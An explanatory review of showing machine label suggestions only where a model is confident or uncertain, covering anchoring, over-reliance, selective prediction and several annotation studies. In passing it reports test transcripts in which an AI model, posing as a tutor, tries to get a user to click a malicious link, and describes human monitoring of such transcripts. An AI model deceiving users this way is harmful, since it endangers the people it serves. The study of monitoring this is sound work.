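# Showing machine suggestions only on items where the model is uncertain

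## What it means to show a suggestion on some items and not others

Data annotation means attaching labels to texts, images or recordings, usually so that researchers can count what is in them or train a machine-learning model on them. Labelling by hand is slow, so many projects have a model suggest labels first and ask people to check them. But people then accept labels they would not have chosen themselves. One remedy is to show the suggestion on some items and hide it on others, depending on the model's confidence. There are good reasons to show suggestions only where the model is uncertain, but also good reasons to show them only where it is confident.

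Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, asked 21 students to sort tweets by their stance on the government's pandemic measures. A tweet could be Unrelated (it mentions no measure), Comment (it mentions one without judging it), Support or Refute. Even four experts who had written the guidelines all chose the same label on only a little over half of 200 tweets. One tweet reported that Naomi Campbell wore a protective suit on a trip. It contains the word "measures", and the model suggested Comment, though the right answer is Unrelated. Seven of the students worked without suggestions. The other 14 saw a suggested label on every tweet. For seven of them, the labels came from a model trained once on the experts' 200 tweets, and for the other seven, from a model that the team kept retraining as the work went on.

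A *suggestion* is a label that a model proposes and the annotator sees before deciding. The model's *confidence* is its own score for how likely the suggestion is to be correct, usually a number between 0 and 1. This score may not match the share of suggestions that are correct, and how closely it does is called its *calibration*. A *gate* is the rule that decides, item by item, whether the annotator sees the suggestion. The German students had no item-by-item gate, since each group saw either every suggestion or none.

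*When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a paper on identifying molecules from mass spectra, describes the usual parts of a confidence-based rule. A scoring function κ gives each item x a confidence κ(x), and someone picks a threshold τ. If κ(x) is below τ, the model abstains and an expert can take over the item. With a higher τ, the model gives fewer answers, with fewer errors among them. In that paper the rule determines whether the model answers at all, but the same score and threshold can determine whether an annotator sees the answer.

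### Four things that can happen to an item

There are three ways to label an item. The model can label it without human review, in which case the Naomi Campbell tweet enters the dataset wrongly labeled as a Comment. An annotator can label it with the suggestion in view, and may catch the mistake or accept it. Or an annotator can label it without a suggestion, which takes the full time and leaves in whatever errors people make unaided.

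The remaining option is to give annotators a different kind of help. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026), annotators corrected boxes that a model had drawn around objects in photographs. One group saw red borders where the model was unsure of a box's position and blue borders where it was sure, so these annotators got a warning along with the suggestion. *Closing the Loop* (2023) showed annotators who were looking for undisclosed advertising on social media ChatGPT's reasoning and the words it had picked out, but not its verdict. The researchers worried that the reasoning would reveal the verdict even with the label hidden, and they found signs that annotators leaned towards it.

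### Anchoring, learning and over-reliance

*Anchoring* is the pull of a displayed suggestion on an annotator's label, away from the label they would have given without it. The idea goes back to Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, then asked them what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

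A person can label an item for the first time only once, so experimenters have to approximate the missing label. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, did this by having different people annotate the same 360 sentences. One student marked up the grammar from scratch and a second checked the result. Two more students each corrected the output of a different parser, a program that works out which word depends on which. The first parser got 82.3% of its labelled links right when measured against the all-human version, but 89.2% when the same output was measured against the version a student had made by correcting it.

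These students had months of full-time practice, so inexperience is a poor explanation. The shift also didn't improve the labels. Where the versions differed, a fifth student, who did not know which was which, preferred the all-human one in 57 to 64% of cases, depending on the parser and the type of label. Other studies have found that people who see a model's labels agree with it more often than people who don't. *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (Schulz, Meyer and colleagues, 2019) reports this for experts, and *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder and colleagues, 2025) reports it for crowd workers on subjective tasks.

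A changed label can also be an improvement. On 60 tweets with known answers, the German students who worked alone were right 71% of the time, and those who saw suggestions from the fixed model were right 91% of the time. An annotator who sees "Unrelated", rereads the tweet and realises that she had misunderstood the guideline is right to change her label. Some movement towards a decent model's suggestion is justified because the suggestion carries information. The number on the wheel of fortune carried no information about Africa, so any movement towards it was pure anchoring.

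When a suggestion is right, an annotator who rereads the tweet and one who merely clicks "accept" give the same label, so we need wrong suggestions to tell which took place. The jump from 71 to 91% is therefore weak evidence, since 97% of the suggestions on those 60 tweets agreed with the experts. The tweets came from the same 200 the team had used to build the model, which probably explains why it did so much better on them than the 68% it reached on tweets kept out of training. The students' handling of bad suggestions on the tweets at large is more reassuring, as they changed a proposed Comment to Unrelated 99 times. Their acceptance rate also held steady, at 73% in the first round and 72% in the second, so there was no sign of growing complacency. However, one student in the retrained-model group spent less than a second per tweet and accepted nearly everything, and the team discarded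 that student's labels.

*Over-reliance*, the harmful part of anchoring, is following a wrong suggestion where the annotator alone would have been right. Many studies instead count every agreement with a wrong suggestion, which can overstate the harm considerably. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) had 51 Hungarian high-school students look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays. Each student recorded a diagnosis, saw the model's, then gave a final answer. The students' final answers agreed with a wrong model in 15.6% of cases, or roughly 400 of 2,550. But students switched from a right diagnosis to a wrong one because of the model in only 59 cases. In most of the 400, the student had already made the same mistake before seeing the model's answer.

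The same display turned 184 wrong diagnoses into right ones and 59 right ones into wrong ones. The benefit looks smaller when the diagnoses are scored against a panel of radiologists' answers, which cover only the 27 images that the panel could classify clearly. By that standard, the display corrected 61 diagnoses and spoiled 40. Participants also gave their own diagnosis before they saw the suggestion. People who have already committed to an answer may be harder to sway, so an ordinary interface that shows the suggestion from the start would probably spoil more than 59.

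### How much gets past people on a task with right answers

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from the tweet study's, tested 2,784 American crowd workers on a factual task, where one might hope these effects would fade. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, one at a time, each with a claim about the company's greenhouse gas emissions in a given year, "according to the AI". The worker had to say whether the figure was correct. Experts had already established the true figures. The researchers wrote the "AI" suggestions themselves to control where the errors fell.

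They also randomly assigned workers to eight groups that differed in three ways. Only some workers had to supply the right figure when they rejected one. The first three suggestions each worker saw were either all right or all wrong. Half the workers could win a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth. The team then scored the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong suggestion. Its main measure of harm was *undercorrection*, the share of wrong suggestions that a worker marks as correct.

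Workers caught 82% of the errors that amounted to a misspelt number, which were the easiest to catch because workers only had to compare two numbers on the same screen. They caught about 77% where the figure came from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions, and 31% where spotting the error took an understanding of the annotation rules. Neither the bonus nor a run of bad suggestions at the start made a meaningful difference. When workers had to type in the right figure, they rejected fewer suggestions and let more errors pass. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so overall accuracy hardly changed, at 68% with the requirement and 66% without it.

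Workers' opinions of AI best predicted how many errors they let through. A week before the task, 1,230 of them had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those who liked AI more missed more errors and were less accurate, while sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct suggestions. The pattern held when the team controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. The same interface can therefore be fairly safe with one annotator and rather unsafe with another, and a rule that decides when to show suggestions using only the model's confidence doesn't account for this difference.

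Beck and colleagues acknowledge a large gap in the experiment, which is that no group worked without suggestions. Undercorrection therefore includes errors that people would have made anyway, as well as errors caused by the suggestion. The 31% figure is the most doubtful. On another table the suggestion was correct, but recognizing this required knowing two ways of accounting for purchased electricity, and only 21% of workers handled it properly. The rest rejected a correct answer because they did not know the rule, which is an error that anchoring cannot explain. The misspelt numbers are better evidence that suggestions influenced people, because hardly anyone who looked at the table would have come up with those numbers alone.

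### The two confidence policies

Under the *uncertain-only policy*, the annotator sees the suggestion only if the model's confidence κ(x) is below the threshold τ. The *confident-only policy* shows it only if κ(x) is above τ. A person labels every item under both policies. At τ = 0, the confident-only policy shows practically every suggestion and the uncertain-only policy shows none.

Showing suggestions only where the model is confident is close to ordinary interface advice. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) includes a guideline to generally "avoid showing results when confidence is low", on the grounds that poor results annoy people and reduce their trust in the product. That guideline is meant for app users, but an annotator's job is to find errors, and trusting the model a little less may help with that.

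People use the phrase "help only on uncertain items" for two different arrangements. In the uncertain-only policy, the annotator labels every item and gets the model's help on the uncertain ones. In the other arrangement, the model labels the confident items by itself and people label the rest. *RadAnnotate* (2026), a system for marking up radiology reports, uses the second arrangement. For one of its four categories, a threshold of 0.74 let the model label 87% of the material by itself and raised its precision (the share of its labels that were correct) from 0.90 to 0.94. For another category, no threshold made the model's labels good enough.

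The second arrangement saves far more labour because nobody looks at the items on which the model is confident. This prevents anchoring on those items, but it also means that nobody can catch the model's mistakes there. If annotators also label the uncertain items without suggestions, the arrangement becomes the *assignment policy*, in which each item goes either to the model alone or to an unaided annotator. Another alternative, the *benefit gate*, shows a suggestion wherever it is likely to improve the final label, whatever the model's confidence.

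### A batch of 1,000 items

To compare these policies, suppose a project has 1,000 items to label, and the model is confident on 800 and uncertain on 200. Let *a* be the model's accuracy on a group of items and *h* the accuracy of an unaided annotator.

| | 800 confident items | 200 uncertain items |
|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy, *a* | 95% | 60% |
| Unaided annotator's accuracy, *h* | 92% | 70% |
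| Items the model gets right | 760 | 120 |
| Items the annotator gets right | 736 | 140 |
| Annotator wrong, model right | about 61 | 36 |
| Annotator right, model wrong | about 37 | 56 |

Over the whole batch, the model and the annotator are almost level, with 880 and 876 right answers. The last two rows are calculated as if the annotator's errors were unrelated to the model's. On the confident items, for instance, the annotator makes 64 errors, and the model is right on 95% of those, or about 61. In practice, some items are hard for everyone, and then the counts in both rows fall by the same amount.

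A suggestion can change the outcome in those two rows. Let *g* be the share of annotator errors that a right suggestion repairs, and *d* the share of correct judgments that a wrong suggestion spoils, which is the rate of over-reliance. Among the uncertain items, *g* applies to the 36 where the annotator is wrong and the suggestion is right, and *d* to the 56 where the annotator is right and the suggestion is wrong. In the X-ray experiment, suggestions repaired 184 diagnoses and spoiled 59, but calculating *g* and *d* would also require knowing how many wrong first answers were paired with a right suggestion and how many right ones with a wrong suggestion.

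An annotator who copied every suggestion would have *g* and *d* both equal to 1 and would be exactly as accurate as the model. An annotator who ignored every suggestion would have both equal to 0 and would waste any time spent reading them. Real annotators fall somewhere in between, and their values may differ between items where the model is confident and items where it is uncertain.

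## The case for suggestions only where the model is uncertain

The case for the uncertain-only policy rests on three claims:

- Items on which the model is confident are mostly easy. Annotators would get most of them right anyway, so a suggestion changes few labels, and a long run of correct suggestions encourages people to click "accept" without reading.
- Annotators need help on hard items.
- The model tends to be uncertain on the items that people find hard, so its confidence score can pick them out.

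If these claims hold, a suggestion is more likely to help on an uncertain item than on a confident one. In the earlier batch of 1,000 items, the model is right and the unaided annotator wrong on about 61 of the 800 confident items, so people would read 13 suggestions for every one that could correct a mistake. On the 200 uncertain items, 36 suggestions could correct a mistake, or one in every five or six. Hiding the other 800 suggestions also protects most of the dataset from anchoring.

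Researchers worried about unthinking acceptance long before language models. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) cites older work on automation in which operators monitored a machine least closely when they trusted it most. There is less evidence of this in annotation. The German students who labelled tweets, for example, accepted about as many suggestions in their second round as in their first.

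The obvious objection is that the model is also most often wrong where it is uncertain. On the uncertain items in the batch, wrong suggestions could spoil 56 correct judgments, while right ones could repair only 36 errors. Suggestions there lower accuracy unless *g*, the share of errors they repair, is more than one and a half times *d*, the share of correct judgments they spoil. To achieve that, annotators would have to tell good suggestions from bad ones on the items they understand least. On the confident items, right suggestions could repair 61 errors, while wrong ones could spoil only 37 correct judgments.

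Supporters of the policy have two replies. First, annotators who know the rule also know that any suggestion they see comes from an unsure model, so they may treat it with more suspicion. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), an experiment with conservation data, gives some reason to think this knowledge matters. People's accuracy on items a model had passed to them depended on whether they saw the model's prediction and whether they knew it had passed the item on. Second, help on an uncertain item doesn't have to be a label. Two recent studies, the most direct tests of the policy, tried several kinds of help on low-confidence items.

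### Fact-checking with help from Gemini

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, asked crowd workers to judge whether sentences written by Google's chatbot were accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from answers the chatbot gave in late 2023 and early 2024. In a typical case, someone asks why some lakes are green, the chatbot mentions phosphorus and nitrogen, and the worker has to check the sentence "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." Workers could search the web. Three trained fact-checkers had already labelled every sentence, and their majority verdict was treated as the correct answer.

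The model was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team had fine-tuned on fact-checks written by people. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The team ran it 50 times on each sentence and threw out the runs with formatting errors, leaving about 33 on average. The most common verdict became the model's label. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict, so a confidence of 0.62 means that 38% of them gave the opposite one. With only two possible verdicts, confidence can't fall below 0.5.

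In the first wave, 475 people worked without help, and each sentence received between five and six ratings. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, the majority rating on a sentence 80.6%, and the model 87.7%. The team then used the model's label on every sentence where its confidence was above 0.62, and the workers' majority on the other 280. This combination was right 89.3% of the time, better than either alone, because people were more accurate than the model on those 280 sentences (71.3% against 60.5%).

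This result is slightly inflated because Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.62 from among the values that gave the highest combined accuracy on the same 1,918 sentences. They acknowledge that they had no separate data for choosing it. The gain over the model alone is about 30 sentences. However, a range of other thresholds below 0.74 also beat the model, and when the team later collected new ratings and kept the threshold at 0.62, the combination reached 90.3%. The new ratings covered the same sentences with the same confidence scores, so we still don't know how well the threshold would work on new sentences.

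Under the uncertain-only policy, people would have labelled the confident sentences too, and the study's own figures suggest that this would have gone badly. On the 1,638 confident sentences, the model must have been right about 92% of the time and the workers' majority about 82%. People did find the uncertain sentences harder, which supports the claim that the model's confidence can pick out hard items. But the confident sentences weren't easy for them either. Roughly 290 of the majority's 370 errors fell there, and the uncertain-only policy would have hidden a mostly correct suggestion on every one of them. (An appendix puts the unaided majority's overall accuracy at 84.7% instead of 80.6%. Even on that figure, more than 200 of its errors fell on confident sentences.)

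Trained annotators would presumably make fewer mistakes on such sentences. The claim that suggestions add little where the model is confident is therefore reasonable for the professional fact-checkers who supplied the right answers here, but false for the crowd workers.

### Ten displays for the uncertain sentences

For the second wave, the team split its pool of workers into ten separate groups of about 72 people each. One group worked alone. The other nine saw different parts of the model's output:

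- *search results*, meaning the model's queries and the pages they returned;
- *evidence*, the quotations that the model had selected from those pages, with links;
- *reasoning*, the model's explanation of how the evidence bears on each claim;
- the *verdict*, "Accurate" or "Inaccurate";
- the model's *confidence* in the verdict, as a percentage and as low, medium or high.

One of the nine groups saw a "debate", made up of one model-generated text in favor of "Accurate" and another in favor of "Inaccurate". Every group that received help read a warning that the model was still learning and could be wrong. The main comparison used the 280 sentences on which the model's confidence was 0.62 or lower.

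Only one display, which showed search results and evidence without reasoning or a verdict, raised accuracy significantly. People who saw it were right 73.3% of the time. The unaided group's accuracy is listed as 69.3% in a chart caption but 67.3% in the statistical appendix. The lower figure fits the detailed breakdown, so the gain was probably six percentage points rather than four.

Splitting the sentences by whether the model's verdict was right shows why the fuller displays did no better:

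| What workers saw | All 280 sentences | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row. People who saw the model's verdict and its reasoning did very well when the model was right, and worse than chance when it was wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research agenda from Google DeepMind, warns of this danger when a system "spoon-feeds" people an answer with a persuasive explanation.

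Of the 280 sentences, a typical unaided worker would get about 49 wrong that the model got right, and about 68 right that the model got wrong. Showing the evidence, reasoning and verdict corrected a net 25 or so of the 49 errors but spoiled about 18 of the 68 correct answers, for a net gain of about seven correct labels. Showing the evidence alone corrected only about 14 of the errors, but on balance it spoiled none of the correct answers. These are net figures because different people saw different displays, so each display may have corrected and spoiled more answers than they show.

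A quotation can help even when the model drew the wrong conclusion from it. A worker who reads that adults need 40 mg of vitamin C a day can do her own arithmetic. Jain and colleagues are cautious about their measure of over-reliance for the same reason. They sorted sentences by whether the final verdict was right, and a wrong verdict may rest on good evidence.

Showing the verdict and confidence score without the reasoning also caused significant over-reliance. There is no sign that a low score made people more cautious. The debate and the bare search results neither helped nor harmed. People may have ignored them, and the debate was twice as long as any other display.

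The group that saw only the verdict is the most relevant to the plain uncertain-only policy, since a verdict alone is a suggested label. When the model was wrong, those workers did somewhat worse than the unaided group, though the difference fell just short of significance. Their overall accuracy was not significantly higher. So the plain policy did little for accuracy here, and the study is too small to show whether it did harm.

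The evidence display's advantage is also uncertain. It beat the unaided group with *p* = .023, but it was one of nine displays compared with that group. If none of the nine had any effect, the chance of at least one result this strong would still be roughly one in five. The evidence display was not significantly better than the verdict alone, though it did beat the debate and the display of verdict with confidence.

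A side experiment points in the same direction. The team offered some workers a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were right. With the bonus, unaided workers scored 68.9% and those with evidence scored 72.4%, a gap too small to be significant in groups of this size. On sentences the model got wrong, the bonus raised unaided workers' accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1%, perhaps because they tried harder. It did not reduce over-reliance among people who saw the verdict and the reasoning. *Bias in the Loop* likewise found that paying for accuracy did not meaningfully change how many errors people let through.

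All nine displays made people slower. Workers took the longest when they saw only search results. They also took much longer with evidence than unaided, possibly because they followed the links. This kind of help improves accuracy but takes more of annotators' time, so it is easier to justify on 280 sentences than on 1,918.

### When the workers had more practice

The team needed more ratings per sentence to measure how evidence would affect accuracy on the whole dataset, so it ran the evidence display again and opened it to everyone who had taken part before. These workers' majority vote was correct on 84.5% of the uncertain sentences. With the model labelling the rest, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%, the study's main result.

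The two-point difference from the 89.3% that the combination reached with unaided workers may come partly from practice. The unaided ratings came from the first wave, when people were newer to the task.

A third wave allowed a fairer test because the team ran the unaided condition and three of the displays at the same time. The workers had more experience by then. Unaided individuals scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the uncertain sentences they scored 74.1%, slightly more than the less experienced workers had scored with evidence. Evidence no longer made a significant difference. Combined with the model's labels, unaided workers' answers scored 90.3%, and those of workers shown evidence scored 90.5%.

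The fullest display, with evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence, now did clear harm, lowering accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. This fits the fact that a better annotator makes fewer errors for a suggestion to correct and has more correct judgments for it to spoil. A project that tests its display on beginners in the first week could therefore be harming the same people's work a few months later.

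The team also tried changing the kind of help according to the model's confidence. Some of the displays that included a verdict did better than evidence on sentences where the model was more confident, so a project could in principle show evidence where the model is uncertain and verdicts where it is somewhat more confident. This mixture did no better than using one kind of help and letting the model label the rest. Where the model was confident, even people with help were less accurate than it was.

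The 91.3% is therefore poor evidence for the uncertain-only policy as a whole. If people had labelled all 1,918 sentences and seen evidence only on the 280 uncertain ones, their overall accuracy would have been about 82.5%, assuming the first wave's accuracy on the confident sentences and the best result with evidence on the uncertain ones. The appendix's higher figure for unaided workers raises this estimate to about 86.6%, which is still below the model's accuracy by itself. Nearly all of the combination's accuracy comes from letting the model label the confident sentences, and helping people with the uncertain ones adds a little.

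### Two candidate answers instead of one

Evidence suits fact-checking because there are sources to quote. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried other forms of help on a much wider range of questions. They used GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. Their 1,886 questions came from nine sources, including long stories with comprehension questions, graduate-level science, logic puzzles and facts to look up online. Three sources were transcripts of AI assistants at work, and the task was to say whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

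The model answered each question 20 times, with a confidence score each time. The team dropped one set of factual questions on which the model was almost perfect. They used some of the remaining questions to adjust the confidence scores and choose thresholds, and kept the other 952 for testing. The model got 68.9% of these right, while the majority answer from crowd workers was right on 49.9%.

The team then offered help only on the questions where the model was least confident, usually the bottom tenth from each source. This gave 191 questions, 122 of them in the test set. In one condition, 46 people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, before answering. Seeing two answers might anchor people less than seeing one, because they have to choose between them.

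Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3% with help, just above the model's own 37.7%. When the team took the majority answer on each question, accuracy rose only from 35.2% to 38.5%. A project that pools several labels per item should expect a gain closer to three points than ten.

About two-thirds of the improvement came from the 46 questions that the model got right, where people's accuracy rose by 17.4 points, from 43.5% to 60.9%. On the 76 questions that the model got wrong, their accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People adopted a suggested answer 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, so they were only slightly selective.

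Xu and colleagues fairly describe this behavior as over-reliance, but the help did no net damage on the questions that the model got wrong, because unaided people had answered so few of them correctly. Across all 191 questions, the team found 24 on which the help led the majority to a right answer that unaided people had missed, and 15 on which it led the majority to a wrong answer when unaided people had been right.

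This may explain why naming an answer helped here but did little for the fact-checkers. On the uncertain sentences, a typical fact-checker had about 68 correct judgments to lose and 49 errors that the model could repair. On the 122 uncertain questions, the corresponding numbers were about 15 and 26. The models were uncertain in both studies, but the two groups of people differed in how well they did without them. To predict whether a suggestion will help, we need to know how good the annotator is as well as whether the model is uncertain.

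The team also read through the questions to see when the two answers were useful. The answers helped most where people could check them easily, as when one led someone back to the right passage in a long story. They did harm on tedious questions, such as deeply nested logical expressions, which a careful person could solve alone but where a wrong suggestion let people skip the work. They also did harm on questions about humour, where people might otherwise have trusted their own sense of the joke. Offering two answers didn't prevent anchoring. On some of the science and logic questions, people seemed to fix on the first answer when the second was right.

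When people mostly adopt the model's right answers, their labels also become less useful as a check on the model. Xu and colleagues combined each group's individual answers with the model's, using confidence to choose between them on each of the 122 questions. At best, the combined answers were 39.3% accurate with unaided people and 39.1% with people who had seen the two answers. Seeing those answers raised people's own accuracy by ten points but didn't improve the combined result, because it mainly helped them on questions the model already got right.

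Participants in the study could use the internet and other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI alone. Some may therefore have had a model's help with their "unaided" answers, which would make the displayed answers look less useful than they are.

### Splitting a question into parts

The other form of help was *subtask delegation*. The model broke each question into smaller ones, nine on average, and gave each an answer and a confidence score. A person had to fill in the answers that scored below 0.8, about a fifth of them, and could overrule the rest. The model then combined the answers into a final one, so the annotator no longer made the final decision. This applies the uncertain-only idea within a single item by directing the person to the parts where the model is least confident.

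The results ranged from promising to very poor, though the samples were very small. On factual questions that require several lookups, the majority got 11 of 20 right with delegation, compared with 9 unaided and 6 for the model alone. People could look up each missing fact separately, and the model could combine them. On comprehension questions, delegation raised the score from 6 of 16 to 10 of 16. But the model answered almost every part itself, and it also got 10 right when working alone, so people deserve little credit for the gain.

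On the graduate science questions, the score fell from 6 of 12 to 1 of 12. These questions require an expert to consider several constraints together, which answering the parts separately doesn't do. On some questions, the model was highly confident in every part, passed none of them to the person, and still gave a wrong final answer.

Delegation did worst on the transcripts of suspicious assistants. Unaided people judged 9 of the 17 correctly, but with delegation all 17 judgments were wrong. In one transcript, an assistant posing as a tutor was trying to get the user to click a malicious link. The model split the conversation into ten questions about gardening, the topic of the lesson, and none about whether the tutor had a hidden motive. Over all 122 questions, individual accuracy was 26.3% with delegation, slightly below the 28.4% for people working alone.

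Telling the model what each task is for could fix part of this. The science questions are a harder problem, because the model sends nothing to the annotator when it is confident but wrong. Any policy that uses confidence to decide where people should look has the same weakness.

### How much room there was to gain

Across all 952 test questions, the best combination of people and GPT-5-mini scored 69.3%, which is 0.4 points, or four questions, more than the model alone. The team had planned the study to detect an effect as large as the one Jain and colleagues reported, and calculated afterwards that it had only a 5.4% chance of detecting one as small as 0.4 points. Such a test gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no effect, so the study can't distinguish a small benefit from none.

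A larger gain was possible in principle. People were right and the model was wrong on 85 of the 952 questions, so always choosing correctly between their answers would have achieved 77.8% accuracy. The confidence rule sent only nine of those 85 questions to people. The model's average confidence was 0.65 on the questions that only people got right and 0.52 on those that both people and the model got wrong. Low confidence was therefore better at identifying questions that both got wrong than questions where a person could correct the model.

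The majority answer among unaided people was right on 35.2% of the low-confidence questions, compared with 49.9% of the full set, which partly supports the claim that a model's uncertainty can be used to find hard items. But seeing the model's guess does little to help an annotator with a question that neither can answer. On the transcripts of suspicious assistants, the confidence score ranked right answers above wrong ones about as often as chance would, so a rule that showed suggestions only on uncertain transcripts would have picked those transcripts more or less at random.

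### Newer models, with help on every item

A larger study by an overlapping team used newer models, but didn't limit the help to uncertain items. In July and August 2026, Shi and colleagues collected judgments from 416 crowd workers on 3,957 questions related to AI safety. Some workers saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet. The team shuffled the answers and hid the model's confidence so that workers couldn't simply pick the first answer or the one with the highest confidence. Other workers used a version of subtask delegation with Google's Gemini, in which the worker reviewed the final answer.

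Overall accuracy, taking the majority answer of three workers, barely changed, at 62.5% without help, 61.7% with the candidate answers and 64.5% with subtasks. But on questions that Sonnet got wrong on its own, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% when they saw its candidates. The equivalent fall with Gemini's subtasks was from 36.2% to 21.8%. In a task that involved spotting unsafe plans for robots and similar agents, unaided people recognised 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans, while those who saw Sonnet's candidates recognised 81.2%.

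When Sonnet preferred a wrong answer but the list also included the right one, workers who chose from the list picked the right answer only 11% of the time on a test of lie detection and 16% of the time on a test of which reply a user would prefer. The order was random, so workers can't have been favoring the first option, as they seemed to with GPT-5-mini. Sonnet's preferred answer may have come with the more convincing explanation.

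The harm on wrong answers is larger than any Xu and colleagues found. An advocate of the uncertain-only policy could argue that this is because people also saw help on items where the model was confidently wrong. That may be right, but the comparison doesn't separate confident items from uncertain ones. Unaided people in the newer study also got more of the model's errors right, so they had more correct answers to lose. The team ran the conditions as separate studies, with no record of random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways. On two of the factual sets, the models that gave the help couldn't search the web, while the versions used for comparison could, so some of the advice was worse than the comparison suggests.

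Subtask delegation was meant to draw on people's own knowledge, but here too they ended up mostly reading the model's answers. On a set of questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts itself and left nothing blank in 86.5% of sessions, so people usually had only a completed form to check.

Shi and colleagues suggest showing evidence without a verdict as a promising next step, but neither they nor Xu and colleagues tested it. The best result for help on uncertain items therefore still comes from one task and a fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro. A newer model may find better quotations, but they may be so persuasive that the reader can guess the verdict, much as ChatGPT's reasoning seemed to reveal its answer to the annotators looking for undisclosed advertising.

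For now, the two studies of low-confidence items favour help that doesn't state the answer. Evidence improved the work of inexperienced fact-checkers without making them worse where the model was wrong, and when they had more practice it did no measurable harm. Candidate answers helped people who were doing badly alone, but only brought them to the model's own level, which a project could reach without paying annotators. Showing only evidence is a narrower policy than showing suggestions on uncertain items, since a list of quotations proposes no label. It also requires tasks with something to quote and annotators with time to read it.

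## The case for suggestions only where the model is confident

Wrong suggestions cause over-reliance, and a model makes most of its mistakes where it is uncertain. A project that hides its uncertain suggestions should therefore avoid most of the harm and keep most of the benefit. In the batch of 1,000 items, the model is wrong on 120, and 80 of those are among the 200 uncertain items. Hiding those 200 suggestions removes two-thirds of the wrong suggestions but only 120 of the 880 right ones.

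Suppose that *g* and *d* are both 0.5 on every kind of item, so that half of the possible repairs and half of the possible spoilings take place. The policies then give these results:

| Policy | Right labels out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | 876 |
| Uncertain-only | 866 |
| Suggestions on every item | 878 |
| Confident-only | 888 |

The order stays the same for any value above zero, as long as *g* and *d* are equal. It can change if annotators are more suspicious of suggestions from an unsure model, which would lower *d* on the uncertain items.

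The argument also requires that confidence separate right suggestions from wrong ones, which it did not do on Xu and colleagues' transcripts of suspicious assistants. It also requires that people who know a suggestion has been withheld work as well as people who never had a model. That may be too hopeful. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) found that clinicians left more conditions untreated when they were told the model was abstaining.

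### How selective prediction works

The theory behind this policy is *selective prediction*, the study of when a model should decline to answer. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* traces it to a 1970 paper by C. Chow. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, declining to answer carries a penalty of *r*, and a right answer carries none. If the model's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, giving it has an expected penalty of 1 − *p*. Under what people now call Chow's rule, the model should decline whenever 1 − *p* is greater than *r*. If the penalty for declining is a fifth of the penalty for a mistake, the model should answer only when *p* is at least 0.8.

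These costs are often hard to specify. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a car's autopilot, where someone would have to assign costs to a crash and to handing control back to the driver. The cost of a mislabelled tweet isn't obvious either. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) contrasts the cost-based approach with one in which the user sets a maximum error rate and the model answers as many items as it can without exceeding it.

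The second approach uses two quantities. *Coverage* is the share of items that the model answers, and *selective risk* is its error rate on those items. To see how they move together, imagine that the model gives only four different confidence scores in the batch, and that each score matches the share of right answers:

| Lowest confidence accepted | Items answered | Coverage | Wrong answers | Selective risk |
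|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 400 | 40% | 4 | 1.0% |
| 0.91 | 800 | 80% | 40 | 5.0% |
| 0.70 | 900 | 90% | 70 | 7.8% |
| 0.50 | 1,000 | 100% | 120 | 12.0% |

Plotting the last column against coverage gives the *risk-coverage curve*. A user who can tolerate 5% errors would pick the second row, and so would someone applying Chow's rule with *r* at 0.2. The curve depends on how well the scores rank the answers. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, selective risk would be about 12% at any coverage. With a perfect ranking, the model could answer 880 items without a mistake.

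### What the theory guarantees

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, analysed this trade-off for an idealised case in which the labels contain no noise and the correct rule is among those the model could learn. With enough data, the model can then approach the best possible curve. Annotation projects rarely meet these conditions, as the experts' disagreements over the German tweets show. Wiener and El-Yaniv, in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, later dropped the noise-free assumption, but compared the model with the best rule it could have learned, which may itself be poor. They also had to approximate their strategy because it was too demanding to compute exactly.

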